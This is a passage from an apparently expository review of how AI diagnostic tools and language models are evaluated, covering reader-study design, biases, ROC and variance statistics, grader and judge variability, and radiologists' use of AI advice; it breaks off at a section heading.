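The FDA wants researchers to write down the hypothesis, the endpoints (the measures that decide the result), the statistical analysis and the criteria for success before the reading starts. They should also justify the number of readers and cases. They must decide in advance how to score the readings, including whether it counts as a detection if a woman has a tumour in her left breast and the reader recalls her because of a shadow in the right.

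The FDA recommends a measure based on the ROC curve, such as the AUC, as part of the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary endpoints. To get both, readers can first make the decision they would make in practice, such as whether to recall the woman, and then rate their suspicion on a finer scale. The decisions give sensitivity and specificity, and the ratings give the curve.

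The Singapore study shows why the order of the endpoints matters. Its main endpoint was the AUC, which rose from 0.84 to 0.86 for junior residents and from 0.85 to 0.88 for senior residents. Neither increase was statistically significant, but sensitivity rose significantly, from 56.9% to 61.6% for the juniors and from 55.4% to 64.1% for the seniors. According to the abstract, the AI significantly improved the residents' performance, but according to the article's conclusion, its overall effect on accuracy was modest.

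The second description is correct by the study's chosen endpoint. The gain in sensitivity still deserves some weight because specificity did not fall in either group. If the residents had only become more willing to call a case cancer, they should have raised more false alarms. Practice may still explain part of the gain.

Goh and colleagues asked the readers whether each woman had cancer, yes or no. In a clinic, a radiologist decides whether a woman needs more tests, which requires much less certainty. This difference probably helps explain why the consultants, reading without the AI, answered "yes" for only 68.5% of the cancers, even though the hospital's records placed 248 of the 250 cancers in the two most suspicious categories. The original radiologists may also have had earlier mammograms or other tests, which the readers in the study did not have.

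When readers answer only yes or no, there is only one threshold, so a reader's AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the consultants that would be 0.82, well below the 0.90 that the article reports. The researchers may have combined several readers' answers into a score with more than two levels, but they don't explain this. A combined score would measure the performance of a group of radiologists, whereas usually only one or two radiologists read a patient's images.

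### Six biases

The FDA's guidance names six sources of bias in reader studies that use stored images. The examples in the table are invented.

| Bias | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The cases or readers don't represent those in the intended use | A company tests a product for general radiologists on breast specialists from one teaching hospital |
| Spectrum | Part of the normal range is missing | The set has large tumours and clear scans, with nothing in between |
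| Imperfect reference | The reference standard puts some cases in the wrong group | A woman counts as healthy because nobody examined her again |
| Verification | The analysis covers only patients whose condition someone has established | The researchers include only women who had a biopsy |
| Reading order | Memory of one reading affects the next | A reader remembers a spot that the AI marked last week and recalls the woman without its help |
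| Context | Readers judge differently because disease is much more common than usual | After seeing cancer in every second case, a reader recalls a woman for a shadow she would normally ignore |

Researchers can control some of these biases. A crossover with a washout removes most of the reading-order bias, and consecutive sampling reduces selection bias. Context bias is harder to avoid, because it comes from enrichment itself. Goh and colleagues did not tell their readers that half the women had cancer, but a radiologist who reads 500 mammograms over six weeks is likely to notice the high rate.

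The FDA is also concerned that readers in any study with stored images know their answers will not affect a patient. They might take less care as a result, or recall more women because no healthy woman will have to come back for a biopsy.

In Zhao and colleagues' review, half of the 34 studies raised concerns about bias on a standard checklist. The median study had between five and six readers and about 160 cases, and on average about half the patients had cancer. In the 23 studies that the reviewers could combine, pooled sensitivity rose from 67% without the AI to 79% with it, and specificity rose from 82% to 87%. These gains are large, but they are a weak basis for predicting the gain in a hospital, because half the studies raised concerns about bias and nearly all the evidence came from enriched sets.

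### Do radiologists read the same way in a laboratory?

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, tested the method itself by showing nine experienced radiologists mammograms that they had already read at work. They mixed each radiologist's past cases with a common set that none of them had read before, and compared the new recall decisions with the original clinical ones. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

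This suggests that a reader study can make radiologists look worse and less consistent than they are. If the unaided readers do worse than usual, an AI that matches them has met a lower standard than the published comparison implies. The AI also has more errors to correct, so its benefit may look larger than it would be in practice.

Soh and colleagues got a different result with ten expert readers from the breast-screening programme in New South Wales. They built a set of 200 past cases for each reader, who judged them in one or two of three conditions: the reader's own clinic, a laboratory set up like a clinic, and the same laboratory without the women's earlier mammograms. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the original decisions was 0.72 in the clinic, 0.73 in the laboratory and 0.69 in the laboratory without earlier mammograms. When readers judged the same cases twice under identical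 conditions, agreement between their two readings was only 0.77, so the first two figures are close to the highest that could be expected in practice.

The room therefore seems to make little difference. *Radiologist Self-training* (2022) is consistent with this: 335 Australian radiologists did about equally well on test sets at workshops and at their own workplaces, though they were not randomly assigned to a setting.

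Soh and colleagues also found signs that readers were more sensitive in the test than in the clinic, the opposite of what Gur and colleagues had reported. Soh and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Gur's radiologists had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory, whereas their own readers had nearly the same information in both settings.

The selection of cases could also explain the higher sensitivity. In five of the ten sets from New South Wales, half of the cancers were ones that the reader had missed in the clinic and a colleague had caught, which fixed the reader's clinical sensitivity on those sets at about 50%. The other five sets contained fewer missed cancers. A reader whose judgement varies a little from day to day would find some of the missed cancers on a second look and would probably miss a smaller number of the easier ones they had caught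 before, so sensitivity would rise even if the laboratory changed nothing.

Laboratory sets often lack earlier mammograms. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies have found that earlier mammograms reduce false alarms without helping readers find more cancers. A radiologist who can see that a shadow looked the same two years ago has good reason not to flag it. A reader study without earlier images is therefore likely to understate specificity, and an AI may appear to prevent false alarms that those images would have prevented anyway.

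Agreement across a group is also weak evidence about any one radiologist. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, compared 83 US radiologists' scores on test sets with their results in practice. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the radiologists ranked in the same order on both. Across all the test sets, it was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and neither differed significantly from zero.

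The correlations varied with the mix of cases in the test. With 30 cancers among 109 cases, they were close to zero. With 15 cancers that were harder to find, the correlation for sensitivity reached 0.46. The effect of difficulty makes sense, because good and weaker readers alike find obvious cancers. The researchers had no clear explanation for the effect of prevalence.

The true correlations are probably somewhat higher than these figures because the clinical records covered few cancers per radiologist, an average of 26 in the main comparison and as few as 10 for some. With 10 cancers, a single miss changes sensitivity by ten percentage points, and random error of that size lowers the measured correlation. Still, a hospital could not use test sets like these to decide which of its radiologists most needed an AI's help.

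### More cancers, more recalls

*Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies* (Gallas, Chen and colleagues, 2019), by FDA scientists, is the most direct test of enrichment. It examined whether small laboratory studies can substitute for large clinical trials, using images from a trial that had enrolled 49,528 women to compare digital mammography with older film. Readers judged each case under two conditions, at least 27 days apart. The study involved no AI, but the design was the same as in a reader study of an AI.

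The researchers ran five studies with 20 radiologists each, using mammograms from women with dense breasts, which are harder to read. Three studies had an approximately normal mix of healthy women. In the other two, nearly all the healthy women were ones the trial's radiologists had wanted to examine further. The researchers told the readers roughly what mix to expect. The table gives the results for digital mammography, with the original trial in the last row.

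| Healthy women in the set | Share with cancer | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ordinary | 10.6% | 0.70 | 68% | 61% |
| Mostly ordinary | 26.6% | 0.72 | 72% | 59% |
| Mostly ordinary | 45.6% | 0.71 | 75% | 53% |
| Nearly all difficult | 26.1% | 0.65 | 71% | 41% |
| Nearly all difficult | 45.2% | 0.63 | 75% | 36% |
| Original trial | 0.8% | 0.78 | 57% | 91% |

When the healthy women were of the same kind, changing the prevalence moved the AUC by no more than 0.02, so the radiologists remained about equally good at telling women with cancer from healthy women. But as cancer became more common, they recalled more of the women with cancer and more of the healthy women, so sensitivity rose and specificity fell. This is reasonable, since a doubtful shadow is more likely to be cancer where cancer is common. Difficult cases affected the AUC more than prevalence did,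 lowering it by 0.07 or 0.08 at similar prevalence.

Across the laboratory studies, specificity rose by 8 percentage points as prevalence fell from 46% to 11%, but it was another 30 points higher in the trial. Prevalence may not explain all of that 30-point difference, because the trial's radiologists could also see the women's earlier mammograms and were making decisions that affected real women.

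The simple correction for enrichment gives the wrong answer here. If we applied the sensitivity and specificity from the first row at the trial's prevalence of 0.8%, we would predict that 1.4% of recalled women have cancer. The trial's own figures give 4.9%, more than three times as high.

Evans and colleagues found the same shift in an experiment that Miglioretti and colleagues describe. They added 100 mammograms with cancer to radiologists' routine work, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases had cancer. The six radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When the same cancers appeared in a test set where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The settings differed in other ways too, so prevalence may not fully explain the difference. But an AI's advantage over readers could be quite different depending on whether they miss 12% or 30% of cancers.

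This is consistent with the finding that radiologists perform better in the clinic. Readers who recall more women will miss fewer cancers, but they can still do worse overall if they raise many more false alarms.

Gallas and colleagues' studies also failed to reproduce the trial's main result for these women. In the trial, digital mammography had a much higher AUC than film (0.78 versus 0.68). In all five laboratory studies, film had a slightly higher AUC, by 0.005 to 0.047, but none of the differences was significant by the researchers' standard.

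The laboratory setting may not explain the different results. The trial's original image-processing software was no longer available, so the researchers used a different product, and they hadn't calibrated the monitors. The trial had also pooled ratings from many radiologists, which can distort an AUC. Even so, someone who had seen only the five laboratory studies would have concluded that digital mammography offered these women no advantage.

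### Which results carry over to practice

A single failure of this kind could be bad luck, so it helps to look at many comparisons. *The Reproducibility of Changes in Diagnostic Figures of Merit* covers 20 laboratory and clinical studies of three changes in breast imaging: from film to digital mammography, from mammography alone to mammography with ultrasound, and from ordinary digital mammography to a version that adds three-dimensional images. The researchers divided the new method's result by the old method's in each study, then tested whether all the studies of the same change could share one underlying ratio.

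Ratios of false-positive rates were inconsistent for all three changes, and the probability of such scattered results was below 1 in 10,000 for each. Ratios of sensitivity were also inconsistent for ultrasound and three-dimensional imaging. Ratios of AUC agreed well for those two changes, with probabilities of 0.39 and 0.87.

Expected utility, which is the sensitivity minus 1.03 times the false-positive rate, also held up. The factor of 1.03 reflects how radiologists in the United States appear to trade missed cancers against false alarms. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, this weighting makes one missed cancer count as much as about 160 false alarms. Expected utility is less familiar than the AUC, but it describes the part of the curve where radiologists work.

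The agreement on AUC has limits. For film and digital mammography the probability was only 0.04, and Gallas and colleagues could not reproduce this comparison. Several of the laboratory studies were small, so their results may look consistent only because they are too uncertain to conflict. All three changes involved better or additional images, whereas an AI adds advice, which readers can follow or ignore. How they respond may depend on how often the advice is wrong. The evidence that AUC gains in AI reader studies carry over to the clinic is therefore indirect.

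With that reservation, a difference in AUC between two conditions is the result most likely to hold in practice, if the same readers read realistic cases in both. Sensitivity, specificity and recall rates depend too much on the laboratory setting to apply directly to practice, and the share of positive calls that are correct is the least likely to hold.

In the Singapore study, the residents' gain of 0.02 to 0.03 in AUC is more likely to carry over to clinical practice than the other results, provided a crossover study confirmed that the AI caused it. The specificity of around 96% and the seconds saved per case were measured with a particular question, an unusual mix of women and a fixed reading order. A hospital planning its staffing would have to measure recall rates and reading times on its own patients, with the AI in use.

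## The statistics of readers and cases

The residents in Singapore gained 0.02 to 0.03 in AUC with the AI. A gain that small might have disappeared with different mammograms or different residents. A reader study samples both cases and readers, so its error bars need to reflect both. Error bars that reflect only the cases show how much the result would vary if the same people read new mammograms. That range is usually too narrow for a claim about radiologists in general.

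Adding cases doesn't make up for having too few readers. Suppose an AI helps some radiologists a lot and others very little, and a study happens to recruit five who benefit more than most. With 10,000 cases, the researchers would measure the benefit to those five very precisely, but they would still overestimate the benefit to other radiologists.

### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

Many researchers analyse reader studies with a model that Obuchowski and Rockette proposed in 1995. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain the model and use it to work out how many readers and cases a study needs. Each reader j has one AUC under each condition i, such as reading with or without an AI. The model splits this AUC into five parts:

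AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The overall level of performance |
| τᵢ | The effect of condition i on the average reader |
| Rⱼ | How much better or worse reader j is than the average reader |
| (τR)ᵢⱼ | How far reader j's response to condition i differs from the average response, with variance Var(TR) |
| εᵢⱼ | Error due to the choice of cases and to the reader's own inconsistency, with variance Var(error) |

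The errors are related because every reader sees the same cases. If the set happens to contain unusually difficult cancers, everyone's AUC falls. The model therefore includes three covariances, which measure how far two errors vary together:

- Cov1 is for the same reader under different conditions.
- Cov2 is for different readers under the same condition.
- Cov3 is for different readers under different conditions.

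The study's result is the difference between the two conditions, averaged over readers. For a single reader, subtracting one AUC from the other removes μ and Rⱼ, so it doesn't matter whether the study recruited good or poor readers overall. This leaves the true effect, two (τR) terms and two errors. The variance of one reader's difference is therefore 2[Var(TR) + Var(error) − Cov1].

Two readers' differences are also related, through the cases they share. Multiplying out the four pairs of errors gives Cov2 twice with a plus sign and Cov3 twice with a minus sign, so the covariance is 2(Cov2 − Cov3). An average over r readers contains r variances and r(r − 1) covariances, all divided by r². This gives:

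Variance of the difference = (2/r)[Var(TR) + Var(error) − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

As the number of readers grows, this variance falls towards 2(Cov2 − Cov3). That remainder arises because a particular set of cases may suit one condition better than the other for all readers, and only more cases can reduce it. Doubling the number of cases halves Var(error) and all three covariances but leaves Var(TR) unchanged. Even with unlimited cases, a variance of 2Var(TR)/r therefore remains, which only more readers can reduce.

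### How many readers and cases a study needs

Hillis and Schartz illustrate this with Van Dyke and colleagues' study of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. Five radiologists read both spin-echo and cine MRI scans from 114 patients, 45 of whom had a dissection. The average AUC was 0.941 for spin-echo and 0.897 for cine.

The estimates from this study were 0.000200 for Var(TR), 0.000802 for Var(error), and 0.000347, 0.000344 and 0.000239 for the three covariances. With five readers, the formula gives a variance of 0.00043. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.021, almost half the observed difference of 0.044. The table shows the formula's predicted standard errors for other study sizes.

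| Readers | 114 cases | 228 cases | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Unlimited | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0 |

According to Hillis and Schartz's program, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC difference of 0.05 needs 213 cases with five readers, 170 with six, or 134 with eight. Over both conditions, six readers would make 2,040 readings and eight would make 2,144, so a researcher can often use more readers and fewer cases, or the reverse, with little change in the total amount of reading.

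Extra cases cannot make up for having very few readers. With three readers, the program found no solution below its limit of 2,000 cases. By its formula, the chance of detecting the difference levels off at about 62%, however many cases the researcher adds. Three readers provide very little information about how much readers differ, so the statistical test requires much stronger evidence.

Many studies are close to this limit. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, reviewed 51 reader studies and found a median of six readers. When a study found no significant change in AUC, researchers tended to blame the study's size rather than conclude that the new method didn't help. They may often have been right, but a study is weak evidence for a method if no result could have counted against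 it. Researchers also rarely publish the variances that the next team would need to plan a better study.

### Fixed readers

A researcher who wants to know only about the readers in the study can treat them as fixed, which removes Var(TR) from the formula. A study with five readers then needs 126 cases instead of 213, but its result applies only to those five people.

Whether readers are treated as fixed or as a random sample can decide whether a result is significant. In the aortic study, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0004 to 0.088 when both readers and cases were treated as random samples, so it just included zero. With the same estimates but fixed readers, the interval would run from about 0.007 to 0.080, which excludes zero. That result would support the claim that these five radiologists do better with spin-echo, but not that radiologists in general do.

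The narrower claim is sometimes the right one. If all five of a hospital's radiologists take part in a study, the hospital may not need to know how anyone else would perform, as long as its staff stays the same. Hillis and Schartz also recommend the fixed analysis as a first step for studies with fewer than four readers. A company selling an AI to thousands of hospitals needs the wider claim, and therefore the wider interval.

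Researchers can also treat the cases as fixed and only the readers as random. A study with five readers then needs 166 cases, but its conclusion applies only to those 166. This makes sense for comparing residents with consultants on a standard test, but less sense for evaluating a product that will be used on new patients every day.

### Showing that a method is no worse

Sometimes a researcher only needs to show that a new method is no worse than the current one. A non-inferiority test can show this. It starts from a margin, which is the largest loss that still counts as "no worse". The new method passes if the confidence interval for the difference between the methods rules out a loss as large as the margin. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a study with few cases and readers will usually miss a real difference.

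Hillis and Schartz use a margin of 0.03. If we apply it to the aortic study as an illustration, the result depends on which method is new. The interval suggests that spin-echo is worse than cine by at most 0.0004, so spin-echo would pass as a replacement for cine. Cine might be worse than spin-echo by as much as 0.088, so it would fail as a replacement for spin-echo. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, and someone who read only that might assume they were interchangeable.

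The size of a non-inferiority study depends heavily on how good the researcher expects the new method to be. Hillis and Schartz assume that the new method is better by 0.02. The study then has to distinguish an advantage of 0.02 from a loss of 0.03, a gap of 0.05, which takes 170 cases with six readers or 213 with five. If the two methods are equally good, the gap is only 0.03. With ten readers, the formula gives about 120 cases under the optimistic assumption and about 470 if the methods are equal.

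A margin of 0.03 is also quite wide for an AI reader study. A method could pass even if it lowered AUC by as much as the residents in Singapore gained.

### Averaging makes readers look worse

In many studies that compare doctors with an AI, the doctors answer only yes or no. Each doctor then provides a single point on the ROC plot, while the AI has a curve. Researchers often average the doctors' sensitivities and specificities separately and check whether the resulting point falls below the AI's curve. *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) argues that this underestimates the doctors, because ROC curves bulge upwards and a point halfway between two points on such a curve lies below it.

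Suppose two readers are equally skilled, and their suspicion is normally distributed among both healthy and diseased patients, with the two averages two standard deviations apart (d′ = 2). One reader recalls 5% of healthy patients and catches 64% of diseased ones. The other has a lower threshold for recall, and so recalls 30% of healthy patients and catches 93% of diseased ones. Their average sensitivity is 78% at an average false-positive rate of 17.5%, but their shared ROC curve gives a sensitivity of 86% at that rate.

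Now suppose an AI catches 82% at the same false-positive rate. It could be worse than both the strict and the cautious reader at telling diseased patients from healthy ones, even though it appears to beat the average reader. If its curve has the same general shape, it would catch only 58% at the strict reader's false-positive rate and 91% at the cautious reader's.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer suggest fitting a summary ROC curve through the readers' points, as researchers already do when they combine studies of a diagnostic test. They applied this method to several well-known papers, mostly by reading the doctors' results off published graphs, so their figures are approximate.

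| Study | AI's AUC | Doctors' summary AUC (95% interval) | Effect on the original comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esteva and colleagues, skin cancer, 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | The average dermatologist had been below the AI's curve, but the summary AUC is higher than the AI's |
| MRNet, knee MRI | 0.94 | 0.95 (0.94–0.97) | Still no clear difference |
| CheXNet, pneumonia on chest X-rays, 4 radiologists | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66–0.83) | The AI's significant advantage is no longer convincing |

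A claim that AI beats doctors can fail for different reasons in different studies. Only four of the 22 dermatologists performed worse than the "average" point, so the averaging was misleading. In CheXNet, the average point was close to the summary curve, but the original test ignored the variation among readers, which is large when there are only four. Neither correction shows that the doctors are better in every case, and for MRNet the original conclusion stands.

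The simple average is still a fair measure of a clinic's current service. If the two readers in the example split the patients equally, the clinic catches 78% of the diseased patients and recalls 17.5% of the healthy ones. Replacing both readers with the AI would catch more disease without more false alarms. The curve, however, is a fairer measure of the readers' skill. If both readers could agree to work at the 17.5% recall rate for healthy patients, the clinic would catch 86% of the diseased ones without an AI.

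A summary curve also depends on assumptions about its shape, especially at false-positive rates where no reader works. With four readers close together, much of the area under the curve is extrapolation. A comparison at the false-positive rates where doctors work would depend less on these assumptions.

Some studies still average human readers' sensitivity and specificity separately. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* does this, although it also compares AUCs. Ranking each measure separately causes a similar problem. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, a study of prolonged seizures in brain-wave recordings, places an AI at the 80th percentile of human reviewers for sensitivity and the 25th for specificity. These ranks do not show that one reviewer matched the AI's sensitivity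 of 87.5% and had a higher specificity, 98.3% compared with 93.9%.

Even that comparison is fragile, because the reference standard was a majority vote that included this reviewer. When the researchers excluded the reviewer's vote, the reviewer's sensitivity was 75% and the AI's was 100%, based on only four seizure cases.

### When the AUC rises and accuracy does not

The choice of endpoint can matter as much as the choice of readers. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Vis-BUS, an AI that marks lesions and scores how likely they are to be cancer. Six radiologists read 258 examinations, half of them with cancer, first without the AI and then with it. For each case they decided whether to recall the patient and gave a score from −100 to +100, which the researchers used only to calculate the AUC.

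| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.953 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy | 79.1% | 83.9% | 0.061 |
| Sensitivity | 94.2% | 96.3% | 0.243 |
| Specificity | 64.0% | 71.6% | 0.069 |

The AI clearly improved the radiologists' AUC, but the study was inconclusive about whether it improved their accuracy. One reason is that the decisions contain less information than the scores. A radiologist whose score for a cancer rises from 20 to 80 ranks that case better, but may have recalled the patient at either score.

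The radiologists also responded to the AI in different ways. AUC rose for all six, by 0.008 to 0.051. Specificity rose by about 20 percentage points for two of them but fell by 12 points for the most experienced breast specialist, whose sensitivity rose by 6 points. The AI apparently made some readers less willing to recall patients and the specialist more willing. In the Obuchowski-Rockette model, such differences increase Var(TR), so a study needs more readers to measure specificity with the same certainty as AUC.

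The published interval for specificity, from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 15.8, may be too narrow. A simple t-test on the six readers' changes gives an interval from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 21. For AUC, the same test gives an interval very close to the published one.

The better endpoint depends on the claim. The AUC gain supports the claim that radiologists can rank lesions better with the AI, but not that they will order fewer unnecessary biopsies, which depends on how suspicious a lesion must look before they order one. Kwon and colleagues, who developed the software, doubt whether a gain of about 0.03 would affect patients, even though they designed the study to detect a gain of that size.

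The endpoints are more likely to agree when an effect is large. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that, with an AI, the AUC rose from 0.689 to 0.909, sensitivity from 54% to 89%, and specificity from 81% to 88%. All three increases were statistically significant.

### Graders, prompts and repeated runs

Evaluations of language models have more sources of variation than reader studies. The questions correspond to cases. The experts who provide reference answers and the people or models that grade the responses correspond to readers. The wording of the prompt also varies, and a model may answer the same question differently on another run.

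The cases in any benchmark can be treated as fixed or random. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on the wider population. A hospital will ask its own questions, so it needs a model that is accurate on the wider population.

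Who grades a case matters even when graders are similarly strict. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a given criterion. Differences in physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variance, and differences between the criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from how individual physicians judged individual cases and from chance. The median number of graders per case was two, which is too few to separate these two sources.

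Even a 2.4% share of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often a physician approves an answer. Averaged over 186 physicians, this variation adds about half a point to the standard error. With three physicians, it adds almost four points, and using more questions would not reduce that contribution.

If the same physicians grade two models, their general leniency cancels out of the comparison, as Rⱼ does, but a physician's preference for one model's style remains, like the (τR) term. Borgohain and Mariathas didn't estimate this preference, which is the estimate most needed to decide which of two models is better.

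Other groups of graders disagree much more systematically. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts scored 360 responses on how well the AI maintained boundaries. One gave 92% of the responses a 2, while another spread the scores over 3, 4 and 5. An average of their scores may not match any expert's judgement. Reporting each expert's scores separately would be more informative and would let researchers ask why the experts disagree.

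Using a language model instead of people as the judge makes grading cheaper, but the choice of judge becomes a source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the same kind of variance model to these evaluations. Adding questions reduces the variance due to questions, but reducing the variance due to prompts or judges takes more prompts or more judges. If a researcher adds thousands of questions but keeps one prompt and one judge, the error bars keep narrowing even though another judge might have given a different result.

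Messing applied this to 141 items from AILuminate, a benchmark of whether models respond safely to dangerous requests. Differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the judges' disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

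In Messing's safety test and a second application, on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Three judges are a small sample of judges in general, so the exact share of variance explained by judge-related differences is uncertain. But that share was still 68% to 83% when Messing left out each judge in turn.

The results were quite different for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that has an answer key and so needs no judge. Differences between questions explained about 80% of the variance, so adding questions was the best use of a small budget. Researchers can find out which factor contributes the most variance in their own study by running a small pilot that varies every factor at once.

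*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends testing a judge model's reliability by rewording the scoring instructions rather than rerunning the same ones, since every user has to choose some wording. In a pilot for the paper, a judge model scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores. That yields a reliability of 1.000, which a consistently bad judge would also achieve. In the paper's simulations, estimates from three wordings ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, so three wordings are too few for a precise figure.

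Some recent studies' error bars still don't account for differences among graders or readers. *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) had people rate models' answers to 70 questions and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the answers' scores but not the raters. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared AI systems with two radiologists on 200 cases and resampled only the patients.

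That chest study therefore treats its readers as fixed, since two readers are too few to support much else. The radiologists were right in 86% and 82% of cases. The margin for calling a system equivalent to a reader was ten percentage points, so a system could be several points worse than one of them and still count as equivalent. The result would also reveal little about other radiologists.

In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), two of four blinded raters scored each consultation, and the researchers tested whether the conclusion depended on any single rater. *Skewed Score* (2025) offers a statistical model with separate terms for graders, questions and their interaction, much like the terms in a reader study.

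The human side of a comparison needs the same care. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professionals in 44 occupations on 220 tasks, such as preparing a presentation or a spreadsheet. Each model produced three outputs per task, and three graders compared each output with a human expert's work, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied in 47.6% of them.

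If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points. But each task, with its one piece of human work, is used in nine comparisons. If those nine always went the same way, the effective sample would be 220 comparisons and the standard error about 3.4 points. The true standard error is probably in between, since human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

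More graders would reduce the noise in judging each piece of work, but they couldn't correct for an expert who did a task unusually badly. The model might then win all nine comparisons. To find out how often that happens, researchers would need several experts to do the same task. A claim about a single occupation would be weaker still, because it would rest on five tasks.

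## Experiments on people working with AI

An expert with an AI can do better than the same expert without it and still do worse than the AI alone. Reader studies usually test only whether the expert improves. Experiments that also score the AI alone on the same cases often show that people leave much of its accuracy unused.

### Radiologists who moved towards the AI but did not improve

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. Along with the X-ray, the radiologists saw the AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI, an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, did not have the histories. The reference standard came from five chest specialists who had both the X-ray and the history, so accuracy here means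 agreement with that panel.

The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An optimal formula for combining a radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's lacked. But the radiologists failed to combine the two effectively themselves. Seeing the AI's estimates reduced the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but brought them no closer to the panel's answers on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

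The AI's estimates made little difference on average because they helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. Distrust doesn't seem to be the main explanation. All the radiologists had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output, and in a survey afterwards only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose the odds of a lung condition are even before anyone looks. The radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients with the condition, so the odds become 3 to 1. The AI detects the same shadow and also puts the odds at 3 to 1. Because both estimates rest on the same evidence, the combined odds are still 3 to 1, or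 75%. A radiologist who treated the estimates as independent would multiply the ratios and get 9 to 1, or 90%. One who also gave the AI half weight, by taking the square root of its ratio, would get about 5 to 1, or 84%, which is still too high.

If radiologists only underweighted the AI's advice, they would lose some of its benefit, but their estimates would still move in the right direction. Double counting can make an estimate less accurate than it was without the AI.

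The experiment also provides some evidence on washouts. In one version, 33 radiologists read the same cases several times, at least two weeks apart. Their estimates moved towards the AI's estimate when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. For chest X-rays, at least, two weeks seems to be long enough for radiologists to forget the AI's advice.

### Which radiologists gain

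The radiologists whom AI helps are hard to identify in advance, so a hospital would struggle to give the AI only to them. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the same series of experiments. Across 15 conditions, the AI's effect on the accuracy of a radiologist's estimates ranged from a loss of 1.3 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. Years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

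Unaided skill also did not significantly predict how much radiologists gained from AI when Yu and colleagues measured the two on separate cases. Using the same cases for both measurements made each additional point of unaided error appear to add about a third of a point of benefit. This method is misleading because radiologists who were unlucky on those cases without AI will appear to improve with it. Claims that the weakest readers gain most should be checked for this error. The Singapore study avoided it by grouping radiologists by training grade instead of by score.

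The size of the AI's error was a better predictor of how its assistance affected radiologists. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points. Errors that large were rare, occurring in 371 readings, compared with 176,130 readings where the AI was within 20 points.

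The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Estimates that were 20 to 40 points too high increased the radiologists' error by 2.9 points, while estimates that were too low by the same amount reduced it by 2.7 points. Perhaps the radiologists tended to overestimate these cases, and the low estimates offset this. Two AIs with the same AUC could therefore differ a lot in how much they help if one produces more confident false alarms.

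### Following wrong advice

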